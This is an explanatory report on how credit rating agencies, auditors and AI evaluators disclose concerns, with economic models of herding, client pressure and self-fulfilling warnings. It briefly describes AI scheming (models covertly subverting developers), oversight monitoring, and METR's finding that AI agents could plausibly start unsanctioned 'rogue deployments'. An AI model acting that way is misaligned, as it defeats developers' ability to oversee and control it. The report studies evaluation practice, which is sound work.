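# How independent evaluators disclose serious concerns, and the incentives that delay them

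## What independent evaluators do, and the steps between a worry and a formal verdict

An independent evaluator is an outside body that judges a company or its product so that other people can rely on the judgment. Lenders want to know whether a borrower will repay, shareholders whether a company's accounts are honest, and governments and the public whether a new AI system is dangerous. They can't easily find out for themselves, because the company holds much of the relevant information. Credit rating agencies and financial auditors have done this work for more than a century. Most AI evaluators, which test the most capable AI systems, date from the 2020s.

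Assessors rarely go from no concern to a verdict in one step. A verdict is a formal action, meaning an official step with consequences, such as a downgrade, a qualified audit opinion (in which the auditor objects to part of the accounts) or a halted release. An early warning signals concern before formal action and without its full consequences. Assessors have much discretion over early warnings, including whether to give one.

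### Credit rating agencies

A credit rating is an opinion about how able and willing a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) describes the usual process. The borrower requests a rating, analysts meet its management, a committee votes, and the agency notifies the borrower before publishing the rating. The agency then continues to monitor the borrower. Ratings run from AAA down to D, for default, and the most important threshold is between BBB-, the lowest "investment grade" rating, and the "speculative grade" ratings below it. Many funds write such thresholds into their investment rules, so a one-notch cut across this one can do more damage than a larger cut elsewhere.

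The mildest public signal is the outlook, the agency's view of where a rating may go over the medium term. S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines the medium term as generally up to two years for investment-grade borrowers and up to one year for speculative-grade ones. An outlook can be positive, negative, stable or "developing", which means the rating could rise or fall.

A watch is more urgent than an outlook. S&P puts a rating under special surveillance, which it calls CreditWatch, after an identifiable event such as a merger or a regulatory decision, or when performance has clearly changed but its analysts haven't yet worked out by how much. They normally finish within 90 days. Fitch Ratings' *Rating Definitions* (2025) uses the names Rating Outlook and Rating Watch for the same pair, and Moody's calls its watch a review.

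Under these definitions, neither a negative outlook nor a CreditWatch placement guarantees a downgrade. S&P Global Ratings also says ratings can and should change without either signal when creditworthiness shifts suddenly, and it does not put every rating under review on CreditWatch. An investor who sees no watch therefore can't conclude that nobody at the agency is worried.

A downgrade, the formal action, tends to raise the borrower's cost of new debt, which can push a weak company closer to default. A warning that helps cause the failure it predicts is called a self-fulfilling warning. This possibility gives agencies a legitimate reason to hesitate, but also a convenient excuse. Large borrowers usually have ratings from more than one agency, and the first to act on a given development is called the first mover. An assessor that instead aligns its judgment or timing with its peers is herding.

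### Financial auditors

An auditor examines a company's annual accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. The auditor first raises any problem privately with management and, if that fails, with the board committee that oversees the audit. Many concerns end there because the company corrects the figures, and outsiders see only the corrected version.

Before issuing a going-concern opinion under American auditing standards, an auditor asks whether there is substantial doubt that the company can keep operating for up to a year past the date of its accounts. Repeated losses or a missed loan payment would raise the question. The auditor then judges whether management's plans for fixing the trouble are likely to work. If substantial doubt remains, the auditor adds a paragraph about it to the published audit report.

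A going-concern warning differs from a qualified opinion, since the accounts of a company that is about to run out of cash can be accurate. It is also hard to classify as either an early warning or a formal action. Investors read it as a warning of bankruptcy, but it is also an official statement, and some loan agreements allow the lender to demand repayment when one appears. Auditors have little to publish that is milder, and nothing as routine as a credit rating agency's outlook.

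An auditor's last resort is to resign. A company listed in the United States must report its auditor's departure to the securities regulator within four business days and disclose recent disagreements over accounting. Outsiders therefore learn that the auditor has left, but often little about why.

### AI evaluators

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Evaluators test what these systems can do (such as help with a cyberattack), whether they act against their instructions, and whether the developer's safeguards would catch them if they did. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or company, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. They define an audit as a systematic examination that gives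 outsiders assurance about claims or compliance with standards. Most outside assessment of AI still falls well short of an audit because it relies on public information and public products.

The field is small. The groups that come up most often are these:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and it names "evidence-backed early warnings" as something the world needs.
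- Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, which Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. It also offers a product called Watcher.
- Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to evade it; according to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees joined a METR employee in a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026.
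- Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining how AI systems behave. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) lists it with METR and Apollo among the few small groups to which developers have turned.
- The UK AI Security Institute, the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that tests models before and after release.

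In the fall of 2026, some evaluators began working inside frontier developers as embedded evaluators, outsiders with access to internal systems or staff. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first. OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but judged that their access fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

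When an evaluator finds something worrying, it usually does more testing before reaching a formal verdict. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A surprising result triggers a week or two of manual work, and a serious one can lead to several weeks of attacks on the model by human experts. This further testing resembles a credit rating agency's watch, a public notice that a rating is under review, except that outsiders aren't told about it.

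The evaluator then reports privately to the developer. The Institute aims to do this before the developer releases a model. METR followed a similar order in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report. The companies could not veto the public report, but they could ask METR to remove material from it, which is called redaction.

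A published review is the next step up. In May 2026, METR released its original review of an Anthropic risk report along with an updated version that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make (METR, 2026). An appendix described the differences. Readers could see both the objection and the proposed fix, which they can't do when an auditor talks privately with management.

The sharpest criticism an evaluator can publish is that the developer's evidence does not support a safety claim. Apollo Research proposes organizing embedded evaluation around such judgments, with evaluators publicly verifying or falsifying specific claims. Calling a claim unsupported is weaker than calling it false, because the system may be safe even if the developer hasn't shown it. Evaluators may have to call claims unsupported more often, since Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, it may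 soon become hard for outsiders to verify claims about loss of control.

Last, an evaluator can withdraw. But AI evaluation runs largely on private contracts, and withdrawing from one does not automatically trigger a public notice, as an auditor's resignation does. In METR's pilot, any participating company could have left without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information.

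None of these steps stops a release. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, leaves developers to choose when to bring in assessors and whether to accept the remaining risk. The AI Security Institute considered the science too immature for independent tests to certify a system as safe. An AI evaluator therefore usually has no formal action to take. The developer, or a government where it has the power, decides whether a release goes ahead, and even the evaluator's harshest public statement is an early warning to them. This is probably the largest structural difference from finance, where a credit downgrade takes effect through contracts and investment rules whether or not the borrower agrees.

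### False alarms and missed failures

A false alarm is a warning about a company or system that turns out sound. A missed failure is a failure that the assessor did not warn of. Suppose an assessor follows 100 companies, 10 of which will fail within a year. It gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100 and must choose how high a score has to be before it warns. With invented but plausible numbers:

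| Warn when the score is above | Warnings | Failures warned of | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 60 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 2 |

The lower bar catches four more failures but raises 15 more false alarms. This trade-off exists because some sound companies score worse than some that go on to fail, so only better information can reduce both kinds of error at once. Which bar is better depends on how much harm each error does. If a missed failure does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm is 3 + 6*k* with the high bar and 18 + 2*k* with the low one, so the low bar is better when *k* exceeds 3.75. An assessor may weigh the harm to itself rather than the harm to the public.

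Errors are harder to count in warnings about AI than in predictions that a company will default, because a default happens on a particular day. METR concluded that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not to make them highly robust. The warning would not be a false alarm just because no such deployment ever came to light, since METR was describing what could happen.

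### Fees and access

Auditors and the large rating agencies use the client-pays model, in which the assessed company chooses and pays its assessor. An assessor that reports bad news may lose the client. S&P Global Ratings defends the model by saying that it allows ratings to be published for free and brings in information from management. S&P also keeps its analysts separate from the staff who negotiate fees. Some agencies charge investors instead, but investors also have interests in the outcome, and agencies funded by subscriptions may get less access to borrowers.

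METR avoids the fee problem almost entirely. It is funded by donations, refuses money from AI companies and from the employees of frontier developers, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers meter use, and this access creates its own dependence. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the pilot. That need was a reason for the silent exit and for METR's fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. A careful evaluator might drop such claims anyway, and METR stands by its conclusions, but its own admission is better evidence that the dependence affected its work than an outsider's suspicion would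 be.

Bak-Coleman (2026), an outside critic, objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, cannot stop the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation. The example is a hypothetical evaluator who fears not being invited back, so it shows that the incentive exists, but not how often evaluators give in to it.

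A developer can put pressure on an evaluator by withholding fees or access, but lost access is harder to replace. A donor or another client can make up a lost fee, but only Anthropic can let an evaluator see Anthropic's unreleased models. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator that loses access to one loses a large part of what it exists to study. A rule can forbid fees, but it could only make access compulsory, because the assessment needs it. Rating agencies value access too, but if a listed company shuts an agency out, the agency can still work from the accounts the law requires the company to publish. An AI evaluator that is shut out has only the public product and whatever the developer chooses to release.

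Some evaluators depend on a developer for both payment and other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would rule out other significant business with the developer and any payment that depends on the findings.

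### What the different kinds of evidence can establish

Economists use models to work out what an assessor would do, given assumptions about what it knows and what it stands to lose. These models are useful for finding reasons for delay that people would be unlikely to think of otherwise, but they can't show how large an effect is or whether the assumptions fit a donor-funded nonprofit.

Researchers can compare many dated credit ratings and audit opinions with dated defaults and bankruptcies to count missed failures and false alarms. AI lacks comparable records. However, the financial records omit private warnings, and when a company avoids failure by acting on a warning, that warning looks like a false alarm.

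Experiments can establish cause and effect because the researchers decide who works under which incentives. However, they tend to study one trade in one place, so applying their results to an AI laboratory requires further argument. Official inquiries can compel testimony and documents, so they come closest to showing who knew what, and when. But they are held after disasters, and not when an assessor withheld a warning about a company that turned out fine, so they can't show how often silence does harm.

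The record on AI evaluators is short and comes from a few organizations. Contracts and laws set out what evaluators may or must disclose, which can differ from what they do disclose. Their published reports contain only what remained after review and redaction, and only occasionally explain how the evaluators decided what to leave out, as METR's account of its pilot does.

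## Economic models of warning early and of waiting for others

Economists have studied why an assessor would warn early instead of waiting to take formal action, and why an assessor with grounds for concern might keep quiet until a peer speaks. Most of their models describe credit rating agencies, so the assumptions need checking before anyone applies the results to AI.

### Accuracy, stability and the milder signal

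People who use ratings want them to be accurate, so that weak borrowers rank below strong ones, but also stable, so that a downgrade isn't reversed a month later, and these aims conflict. Cantor and Mann (2006), in *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability*, trace the wish for stability to decisions that are expensive to undo. When an agency cuts a bond to speculative grade, some fund managers have to sell it. If the agency soon restores the rating, they may buy the bond back, having paid for two trades with no benefit. Cantor and Mann wrote for Moody's, which had an interest in finding that its customers like ratings that change slowly, but Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher (2013), in *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, report the same preference and the same reason for it.

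The conflict exists because evidence arrives gradually. A bad quarter may be a blip or the start of a decline. An agency that reacts at once catches declines sooner but has to reverse itself after blips. To measure this trade-off, Cantor and Mann compared Moody's ratings of 2,820 borrowers from 1999 to 2005 with ratings that a formula produced from companies' stock prices and debts. The formula's ratings predicted default within a year somewhat better, with a ranking accuracy score of about 85%, against a little over 80% for Moody's. But they changed 18 times as often, and only about 14% of them stayed the same over a year, compared with 78% of Moody's ratings. When Cantor and Mann let the formula's ratings change only after a gap of five notches had opened, the two systems were about equally stable and Moody's was slightly more accurate.

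Outlooks and watches avoid part of this conflict. The rating doesn't change, so no fund has to sell, and readers who want the latest evidence can find it in the watch. Moody's uses these signals when the risk points in one direction but there is still a substantial chance that it would have to reverse a rating change within about a year. In January 2002 it considered reacting faster and perhaps dropping outlooks. After more than 35 meetings with borrowers, investors and regulators, it left its practices largely unchanged.

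A rating agency's watch works as an early warning only while few contracts depend on it. If funds rewrote their rules to force a sale whenever a watch appeared, the watch would become a formal action, and agencies would soon want a milder warning to issue first. By the same reasoning, AI evaluators need a separate early warning less than rating agencies do, because even their harshest reports have no automatic consequences and a later correction does readers little harm. If AI evaluators are cautious, the harm from reversing a report probably isn't the reason.

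### The watch as a bargain

In *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms*, Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits (2006) describe a different use for the watch, as the start of a negotiation. The agency notices a change at a company, asks management what it plans to do, and puts the rating on watch. Management promises specific repairs, often with targets and deadlines. If the company delivers, the agency can confirm the rating. If it doesn't, the agency may downgrade it. Economists call this an implicit contract because nobody signs anything.

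In an earlier working paper of the same title, Boot and Milbourn (2002) model why a company would keep an unsigned promise. In their model, enough investors act on the rating to make the promise worth keeping. The example below follows their steps with invented numbers.

A company needs to borrow 100. If it is a good company, it can choose between a safe project, which pays 142 for certain, and a risky one, which pays 150 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The risky project pays 120 on average, so the safe one creates more value. Other companies are "lemons" that have only the risky project. Lenders know that 75% of companies are good, but they can't tell which ones, and they can't see which project a company picks. Competition among lenders means that they ask for just enough to break even on average. (The model leaves out ordinary interest.)

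Let *I* be the loan, *β* the share of good companies and *γ* the chance that the risky project pays. If lenders expect good companies to choose the safe project, all the good companies will repay, and so will 80% of the lemons. The repayment that lenders ask for is then

*F*(safe) = *I* / (*β* + (1 − *β*)*γ*) = 100 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 105.3

If lenders expect good companies to gamble as well, every loan has only an 80% chance of repayment, and they ask for

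*F*(risky) = *I* / *γ* = 100 / 0.8 = 125

Now take the company's side. If it owes *F*, the safe project leaves it with 142 − *F*. The risky project leaves it with 0.8 × (150 − *F*) on average, because a company whose project fails repays nothing. The safe project is at least as good when

142 − *F* ≥ 120 − 0.8*F*, which means *F* ≤ 110

So a good company that owes 105.3 plays safe, because it keeps 36.7 on average that way and 35.8 if it gambles. If the same company owes 125, it gambles, because it then keeps 20 on average instead of 17. Lenders' expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling, since lenders who expect companies to play safe charge little enough that they do, while lenders who expect gambling charge enough to cause it. The gambling outcome wastes 22 per good company, and it can occur even when nothing is wrong with the company.

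A rating can settle which outcome occurs. Suppose that a share *α* of the money comes from funds whose rules let them buy only highly rated bonds. When the agency gives the safe rating, these funds lend at 105.3. In the worst case all the other lenders still expect a gamble and ask for 125, so the company owes a mixture of the two. It stays safe if

105.3*α* + 125(1 − *α*) ≤ 110, which means *α* ≥ (125 − 110) / (125 − 105.3) ≈ 0.76

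Once funds that follow the rating supply more than about 76% of the money, a good company plays safe whatever everyone else believes. The other lenders know this, so they also lower the repayment they ask for to 105.3. The threshold would fall to about 65% if 90% of companies were good. If fewer than about 55% were good, the bad companies would raise even the lower repayment above 110, and no share of funds that follow the rating would be enough to make good companies play safe.

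The agency in this model knows nothing that lenders don't. It bases its rating on the company's promise, which the company has reason to keep because a downgrade would drive the funds away. If the model is right, a downgrade after a watch is bad news in itself, because it means the company failed to keep its promise. Boot and Milbourn point out that stock prices tend to fall after downgrades and hardly react to upgrades. This is consistent with the model, but it would also be expected if companies announced their own good news and left the bad news to the agencies.

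Boot and Milbourn also assume that the agency has no internal conflict of interest and wants the good outcome, so their model can explain why a watch is useful but not why an agency would hold one back. The bargain fails if the company has no need to borrow soon. It can also fail when investors' beliefs are too far apart for the rating to bring them together, which is when coordination would be most valuable.

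METR's practice of reporting privately to a developer before publishing is a little like this bargain, because the developer gets a chance to fix the problem first. But METR has no equivalent of the 76% of the money that follows the verdict, so a developer that doesn't keep a promise risks little more than bad publicity. In the model, an assessor's bargaining power comes from the people who act on its verdict, regardless of how good its analysis is.

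### Learning from other assessors

Early warnings can be useful, but an assessor may still wait. Economists have proposed several reasons for this, which are easy to confuse but call for different remedies. The assessor may be learning from its peers, avoiding blame by acting as they do, protecting its relationship with the client, or trying not to cause the failure it fears.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, studied people who make the same decision one after another and can see what earlier people chose. It is rational for them to consider those choices, because earlier people may know something they don't. Banerjee showed that people then copy others instead of using their own information, which makes the group worse off.

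A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could silence assessors. Several of them examine a company in turn. The company is equally likely to be failing or sound, and each assessor's private evidence points the right way 70% of the time. Each one warns if it thinks failure is more likely than not, and goes by its own evidence if the odds are even. If the first two see reassuring evidence, they keep quiet. If the third then finds something troubling, it would put the chance of failure at 70% on its own evidence, but the silence of the first two lowers its estimate to 30%, so it keeps quiet too. The fourth learns nothing from the third's silence, because the third would have kept quiet whatever it found. The fourth and all later assessors are therefore in the same position as the third, and none of them warns, whatever they find. If the company is failing, the chance that the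 first two assessors both see misleading evidence is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. At least 9% of failing companies would therefore get no warning, even from twenty assessors who had ample evidence between them.

One objection is that real decisions aren't all-or-nothing. If assessors could express degrees of concern, later ones could infer the earlier ones' evidence more exactly, and the herd should break up. This is a decent argument for a graded scale such as outlook, watch and downgrade. But Chari and Kehoe, who studied investors, found that herds return in models with graded decisions when people can choose when to act instead of taking fixed turns. Assessors also choose when to warn, and can see what their peers do while they wait.

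Watching peers can also reduce how much evidence evaluators gather. *Do credit rating agencies piggyback?* (Gomes, 2015) models two agencies that rate the same country. Each pays for its own readings of the country's creditworthiness and can also see the other's rating. To make its rating as precise as possible, an agency should weight each agency's readings in proportion to their number, so an agency with 6 readings whose peer has 18 should put only 25% of the weight on its own. Knowing this, both agencies gather fewer readings. If the first readings are expensive and later ones are cheap, as when an agency has to set up a team in a new country, the two agencies together can gather fewer readings than one would alone.

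Setting up secure access to an unreleased AI model probably has a similar cost structure. But an AI evaluator often can't see what its peers have found, or even whether they have looked, so it can't easily rely on their results. It could also wrongly treat a peer's silence as reassurance when the peer had no access, or found a problem and is still discussing it privately with the developer.

### Sharing the blame

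An assessor may also imitate its peers without learning anything from them. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputation may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. The key assumption, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in *Reputational Herding*, is that smart people see parts of the same truth while others see unrelated noise. Agreeing with other managers therefore makes a manager look competent, even if they all turn out to be wrong.

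The size of this effect can be surprising. Suppose that half of all assessors are competent. The competent ones all see the same evidence about a company, which points the right way 75% of the time, and the incompetent ones in effect toss a coin. Onlookers know this and expect honest reports. Two assessors, A and B, look at a company that later fails. The onlookers can then work out how likely A is to be competent:

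| Before the failure | Chance that A is competent |
|---|---|
| A and B both warned | 64% |
| Only A warned | 50% |
| Neither warned | 50% |
| Only B warned | 17% |

A's reputation started at 50%. If the company fails, A's reputation does not fall when both A and B missed the failure, but it falls sharply when only A missed it. Nor does it rise when only A warned, because a competent B would have seen the same evidence and warned too. If the company survives, the same figures apply with warning and silence swapped: A is at 64% if both kept quiet and at 17% if only A warned. So once B has kept quiet, silence is at least as good for A's reputation as warning, whether the company fails or survives and whatever A has found.

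Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding doesn't generally need this shared evidence. Even if competent assessors see unrelated evidence, a peer's decision is a clue to what will happen, and an assessor that wants to look competent will lean towards the judgment most likely to prove right. But shared evidence is what makes it safer to be wrong with others than alone. AI evaluators seem better placed than rating agencies in this respect, because they run different tests with different access, while agencies read much the same accounts. A lone warning from an evaluator that has spent weeks inside a developer therefore needn't make it look incompetent. This protects evaluators only if readers know who had access to what, which is a good reason for evaluators to publish that information.

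### Losing the client

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro model an agency that is paid by the companies it rates. The agency posts a fee, studies an investment and forms a private view of it. It then proposes a rating, and the company decides whether to pay to have it published. Companies don't pay for bad ratings, so an honest bad rating earns the agency nothing, while an inflated rating earns the fee but puts the agency's reputation at risk if the investment defaults.

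Let *φ* be the fee and *ρ* the value of the agency's reputation, meaning the future profits it would lose if investors caught it lying. Let *e* be the chance that the agency's private view is right, and *p* the chance that a bad investment defaults. An agency with a bad private view inflates the rating when

*φ* > *e* × *p* × *ρ*

If a rating agency's fee is 1, its reputation is worth 20, its private view is right 80% of the time and 10% of bad investments default, the expected cost of lying is 1.6, which exceeds the fee, so the agency tells the truth. In a boom, when only 5% of bad investments default, the expected cost falls to 0.8 and the agency inflates its rating. Bolton and colleagues add that booms bring in more investors who take ratings at face value, so companies will pay more for a good one. Large and repeat clients also increase the temptation to inflate.

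When two agencies compete, a company can shop around and publish only the better rating. Bolton and colleagues find that, over a broad range of assumptions, two competing agencies serve the market less well than one, even though two opinions contain more information. They propose making companies pay before they see the rating and making agencies disclose every rating they produce. They acknowledge that under this scheme an agency, sure of its fee, has less reason to do careful work.

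This model covers the first rating, but the same comparison applies to a later warning. Agencies also collect annual fees, so an agency that stays silent about a weakening client earns another fee each year, and each year the client survives makes the silence look reasonable.

In the inequality, *φ* can stand for anything the assessor would lose by reporting honestly, including access to unreleased models as well as money. It could therefore be above zero even for METR, which takes no fees from AI companies. Access also affects *e*, since an evaluator that is shut out will judge the next model less well.

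### Bringing on the failure

Apart from its own interests, a rating agency has one reason to stay silent, which is that a bad rating can cause a good company to fail. In the lending example above, a bad rating would drive the funds away. The remaining lenders might then ask for 125, and a good company that would otherwise never have failed would start gambling and fail one time in five.

Jorge (2012), in *Endogenous Credit Ratings*, models a similar problem for governments. Suppose a government owes 100 and can repay 60 from its own resources, so it needs the holders of the other 40 to renew their loans. If they do, everyone gets paid. But a lender who expects most of the others to refuse will refuse too, and the government then defaults on debts it could have met. Lenders can't see one another's intentions, but they can all see the rating, and each knows the others are watching it. When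 a government is near default, a small downgrade can therefore lead many lenders to refuse at once. Cantor and Mann, writing from inside the ratings industry, concede that a downgrade can in extreme cases lead to default.

In Jorge's model, a rating agency takes its own influence into account, and near the threshold it makes large, abrupt rating cuts in response to small changes. The model therefore doesn't quite predict that agencies will be slow to warn about fragile borrowers. Fear of causing a failure leads to delay only if the agency minds the harm or expects blame for it. An agency that cares only about its record of being right has little to fear, because a failure it helped to cause will look like proof that it was right.

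Little of this applies to AI, because calling a model dangerous doesn't make it more dangerous, whereas calling a bank weak can make it weaker. The main exception is a flaw in a model's safeguards that outsiders could exploit as soon as they read about it. An evaluator that finds such a flaw has a good reason to withhold the details until the developer has fixed it, but not to hide that it found a serious one. For most other concerns, an evaluator that justifies a long silence by the harm a warning might do has a weaker argument than a rating agency would.

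### Whose reputation matters

Economic models only partly support rating agencies' frequent claim that they won't mislead anyone because their business depends on their reputation.

In *Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry*, Mariano (2012) models rating agencies without conflicts of interest to isolate the effect of reputation. One type of agency always identifies good and bad projects correctly, and the other has private evidence no better than a coin toss. Outsiders don't know an agency's type, and its reputation is the probability they assign to its being the accurate type. The accurate type always reports what it sees, while the other knows its evidence is uninformative and tries to pass for accurate.

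A weak agency without rivals mostly follows public opinion. If opinion strongly favours a project, the agency gives a good rating whatever its own evidence. But if opinion is only mildly favourable, it may give a bad rating against both public opinion and its own evidence, because a bad rating may cause a good project to fail, and then nobody can tell that the rating was wrong. In this case, the self-fulfilling effect of warnings encourages too many of them. Giving such a rating is worthwhile only if the agency already has a good reputation. If half of good projects would fail after a bad rating, its reputation has to be above 75%.

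When rivals might replace the agency, it has to prove that it is the accurate type by contradicting public opinion and turning out to be right. So a weak agency with rivals warns more than a monopolist would when optimism is high, and less when the outlook is already poor. Mariano then lets the company ask a newcomer for a second opinion whenever the established agency gives a bad rating. The established agency responds by giving more good ratings, to deny the newcomer a chance to prove itself. The newcomer may repeat a bad first rating if public opinion is poor or the first agency is highly regarded. A first warning from a respected assessor therefore brings in followers that one from an obscure assessor would not.

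A rating agency can also exploit a good reputation. In the model of Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), *Rating the raters*, fear for its reputation keeps a fee-paid agency honest only if a large enough part of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency is too lax at least some of the time, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates ratings.

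But credit rating agencies can also gain from being critical. They sometimes rate companies that haven't asked for it, and *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2013) shows that an unfavourable rating of this kind can improve an agency's standing with investors, because it demonstrates that the agency will publish bad news. It can also frighten other companies into paying for ratings, so agencies have a financial motive as well.

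Mariano's results are more troubling for donor-funded AI evaluators because they don't depend on fees. An evaluator that doubts its own methods has reason to go along with general opinion however it is funded. Mathis and colleagues' result matters more for commercial evaluators, since testing frontier models is complex work for very few customers. Any evaluator can test publicly available models without an invitation, which gives it a way to show that it will criticise a developer.

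### A worked example: when one warning brings the rest

The incentives to wait can be put into a single calculation. The numbers here are invented and the units arbitrary. Several assessors follow the same company and share the same estimate, *q*, of the chance that it will fail. Each one can warn or stay silent, and each bears these costs:

| | Peers are silent | Peers warn |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of silence, if the company fails | 40 | 100 |
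| Cost of warning, in any event | 10 | 3 |
| Extra cost of warning, if the company survives | 20 | 8 |

The difference between 40 and 100 reflects shared blame. The 10 is what an angry client can take away, which falls to 3 when the client would have to punish everybody.

If its peers are silent, an assessor that gives failure a probability of *q* expects to lose 40*q* by staying silent and 10 + 20(1 − *q*) by warning. Warning has the lower expected loss when 60*q* > 30, so the assessor needs to believe that failure is more than 50% likely. If its peers have warned, it expects to lose 100*q* by staying silent and 3 + 8(1 − *q*) by warning. Warning then has the lower expected loss when 108*q* > 11, which means *q* is above about 10%.

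An assessor that puts the chance of failure between 10% and 50% therefore does whatever its peers do. Suppose every assessor puts it at 30%. If the others stay silent, an assessor expects to lose 12 by staying silent and 24 by warning, so it stays silent. If the others warn, it expects to lose 30 by staying silent and 8.6 by warning, so it warns. Universal silence and universal warning are both stable, and an outsider who saw only the silence could not tell that every assessor thought there was a 30% chance of failure. The assessors would all prefer universal warning, at a loss of 8.6 each, to universal silence, at 12 each, but none wants to warn first because it would expect to lose 24 if the others stayed silent.

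A cluster of warnings is therefore weak evidence of sudden deterioration. The estimate could rise gradually from 10% to 50% without any public warning, and then one warning would prompt all the others. British Telecom's downgrade in 2000 shows how close together agencies can act. Boot and Milbourn record that S&P put the company on negative watch on April 24 and cut its rating on August 24, while Moody's did the same on May 4 and September 6. The second agency may have been waiting for the first, or both may have been reading the same news. Dates alone can't show which explanation is right, and tests on rating records have to separate the two.

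The example also allows a rough comparison of remedies. If the client could take away only 2 from a lone warner instead of 10, the lone warner's threshold would fall from 50% to about 37%. If missing a failure meant a loss of 100 whether or not peers had missed it too, the threshold would fall to 25%. A milder signal would also help. Suppose a lone assessor loses 4 by issuing a watch, plus 6 if the company survives, and the watch protects it from blame as fully as a blunt warning would. Its threshold for issuing the watch would then be about 22%. The assumption of equal protection is generous, because readers may not forgive an assessor that put a company on watch and left it there until it collapsed.

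With these numbers, only one assessor needs a lower threshold than the rest for all of them to warn. When it warns, the others' threshold drops to 10% and they follow. The same mechanism can also spread a false alarm. At 15%, each assessor warns once its peers have, although all would have been better off if none had.

### Failures that come to light, and assessors with names

Reputation can discipline an assessor only if people eventually find out whether it was right. In Mariano's model, everyone sees whether the project succeeded. Bolton and colleagues go further and assume that after a default investors can tell exactly whether the agency lied, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". Corporate defaults are at least public and fairly frequent, but government defaults are much rarer, and Gomes notes that this makes an agency's country ratings hard to judge even years later.

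Suppose, in the worked example, that only some failures become public, and that an assessor whose warning isn't publicly borne out suffers the same penalty as for a false alarm. The lone assessor now warns only if the chance of a *visible* failure exceeds 50%. If 60% of failures become visible, it has to be about 83% sure of a failure before it warns, and if only half do, it won't warn even when it is certain.

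AI evaluators are close to that situation, since they often warn about what a system could do, and any harm may happen inside a company that doesn't announce it. An evaluator may therefore never face consequences for staying silent, or be proved right if it warned. The finance models' assumption that outcomes become known is probably the one that applies least well to AI. This suggests that reputation alone will do less to encourage warnings about AI than it does in credit markets, where it has not worked especially well.

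The models also assume that people can tell assessors apart. The penalty of 100 for missing what others saw applies only if readers remember who warned and who didn't. If they blame the whole profession equally, the penalty drops to 40, and the confidence a follower needs before joining in rises from about 10% to 23%. Bolton and colleagues suggest that investors might punish the whole industry when they catch any one agency lying. AI evaluators are easier to tell apart because there are few of them and several publish under their own names, so readers can often find out which ones raised a concern. It is harder to learn which of the others had seen the same evidence and said nothing.

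## What rating records show about early warnings and first movers

Rating agencies date every outlook, watch and downgrade they publish, so researchers can check which early warnings came true, how investors responded, which agency acted first and whether it lost business afterwards.

### How often a watch comes true

By convention, an outlook means that the rating has at least a one-in-three chance of moving in the stated direction (Klusak, Kraemer and Vu, 2022, *First-mover disadvantage*). More than half of all watches have historically ended in a rating change.

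Negative watches have ended in downgrades more often than that. In *The Economics of Rating Watchlists*, Hirsch and Bannier (2008) found that 64% of Moody's negative watches from 1982 to 2004 ended in a downgrade. In *Does the Early Bird Get the Worm?*, Chakravarty, Chiyachantana and Lee (2008) put the figure at 85% for 1997 to 2004. Both studies used Moody's data, so the gap may come from which companies and watches each one included.

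Both figures are far above the usual rate of downgrades. By Hirsch and Bannier's counts, Moody's rated 9,198 borrowers in 2003, downgraded 453 without a watch and put 742 on negative watch. If 64% of those watches ended in a downgrade, Moody's made about 930 downgrades that year, or roughly one for every ten borrowers. A negative watch typically lasts about three months, so it raises the chance of a downgrade from around 10% over a year to at least 64% over those few months.

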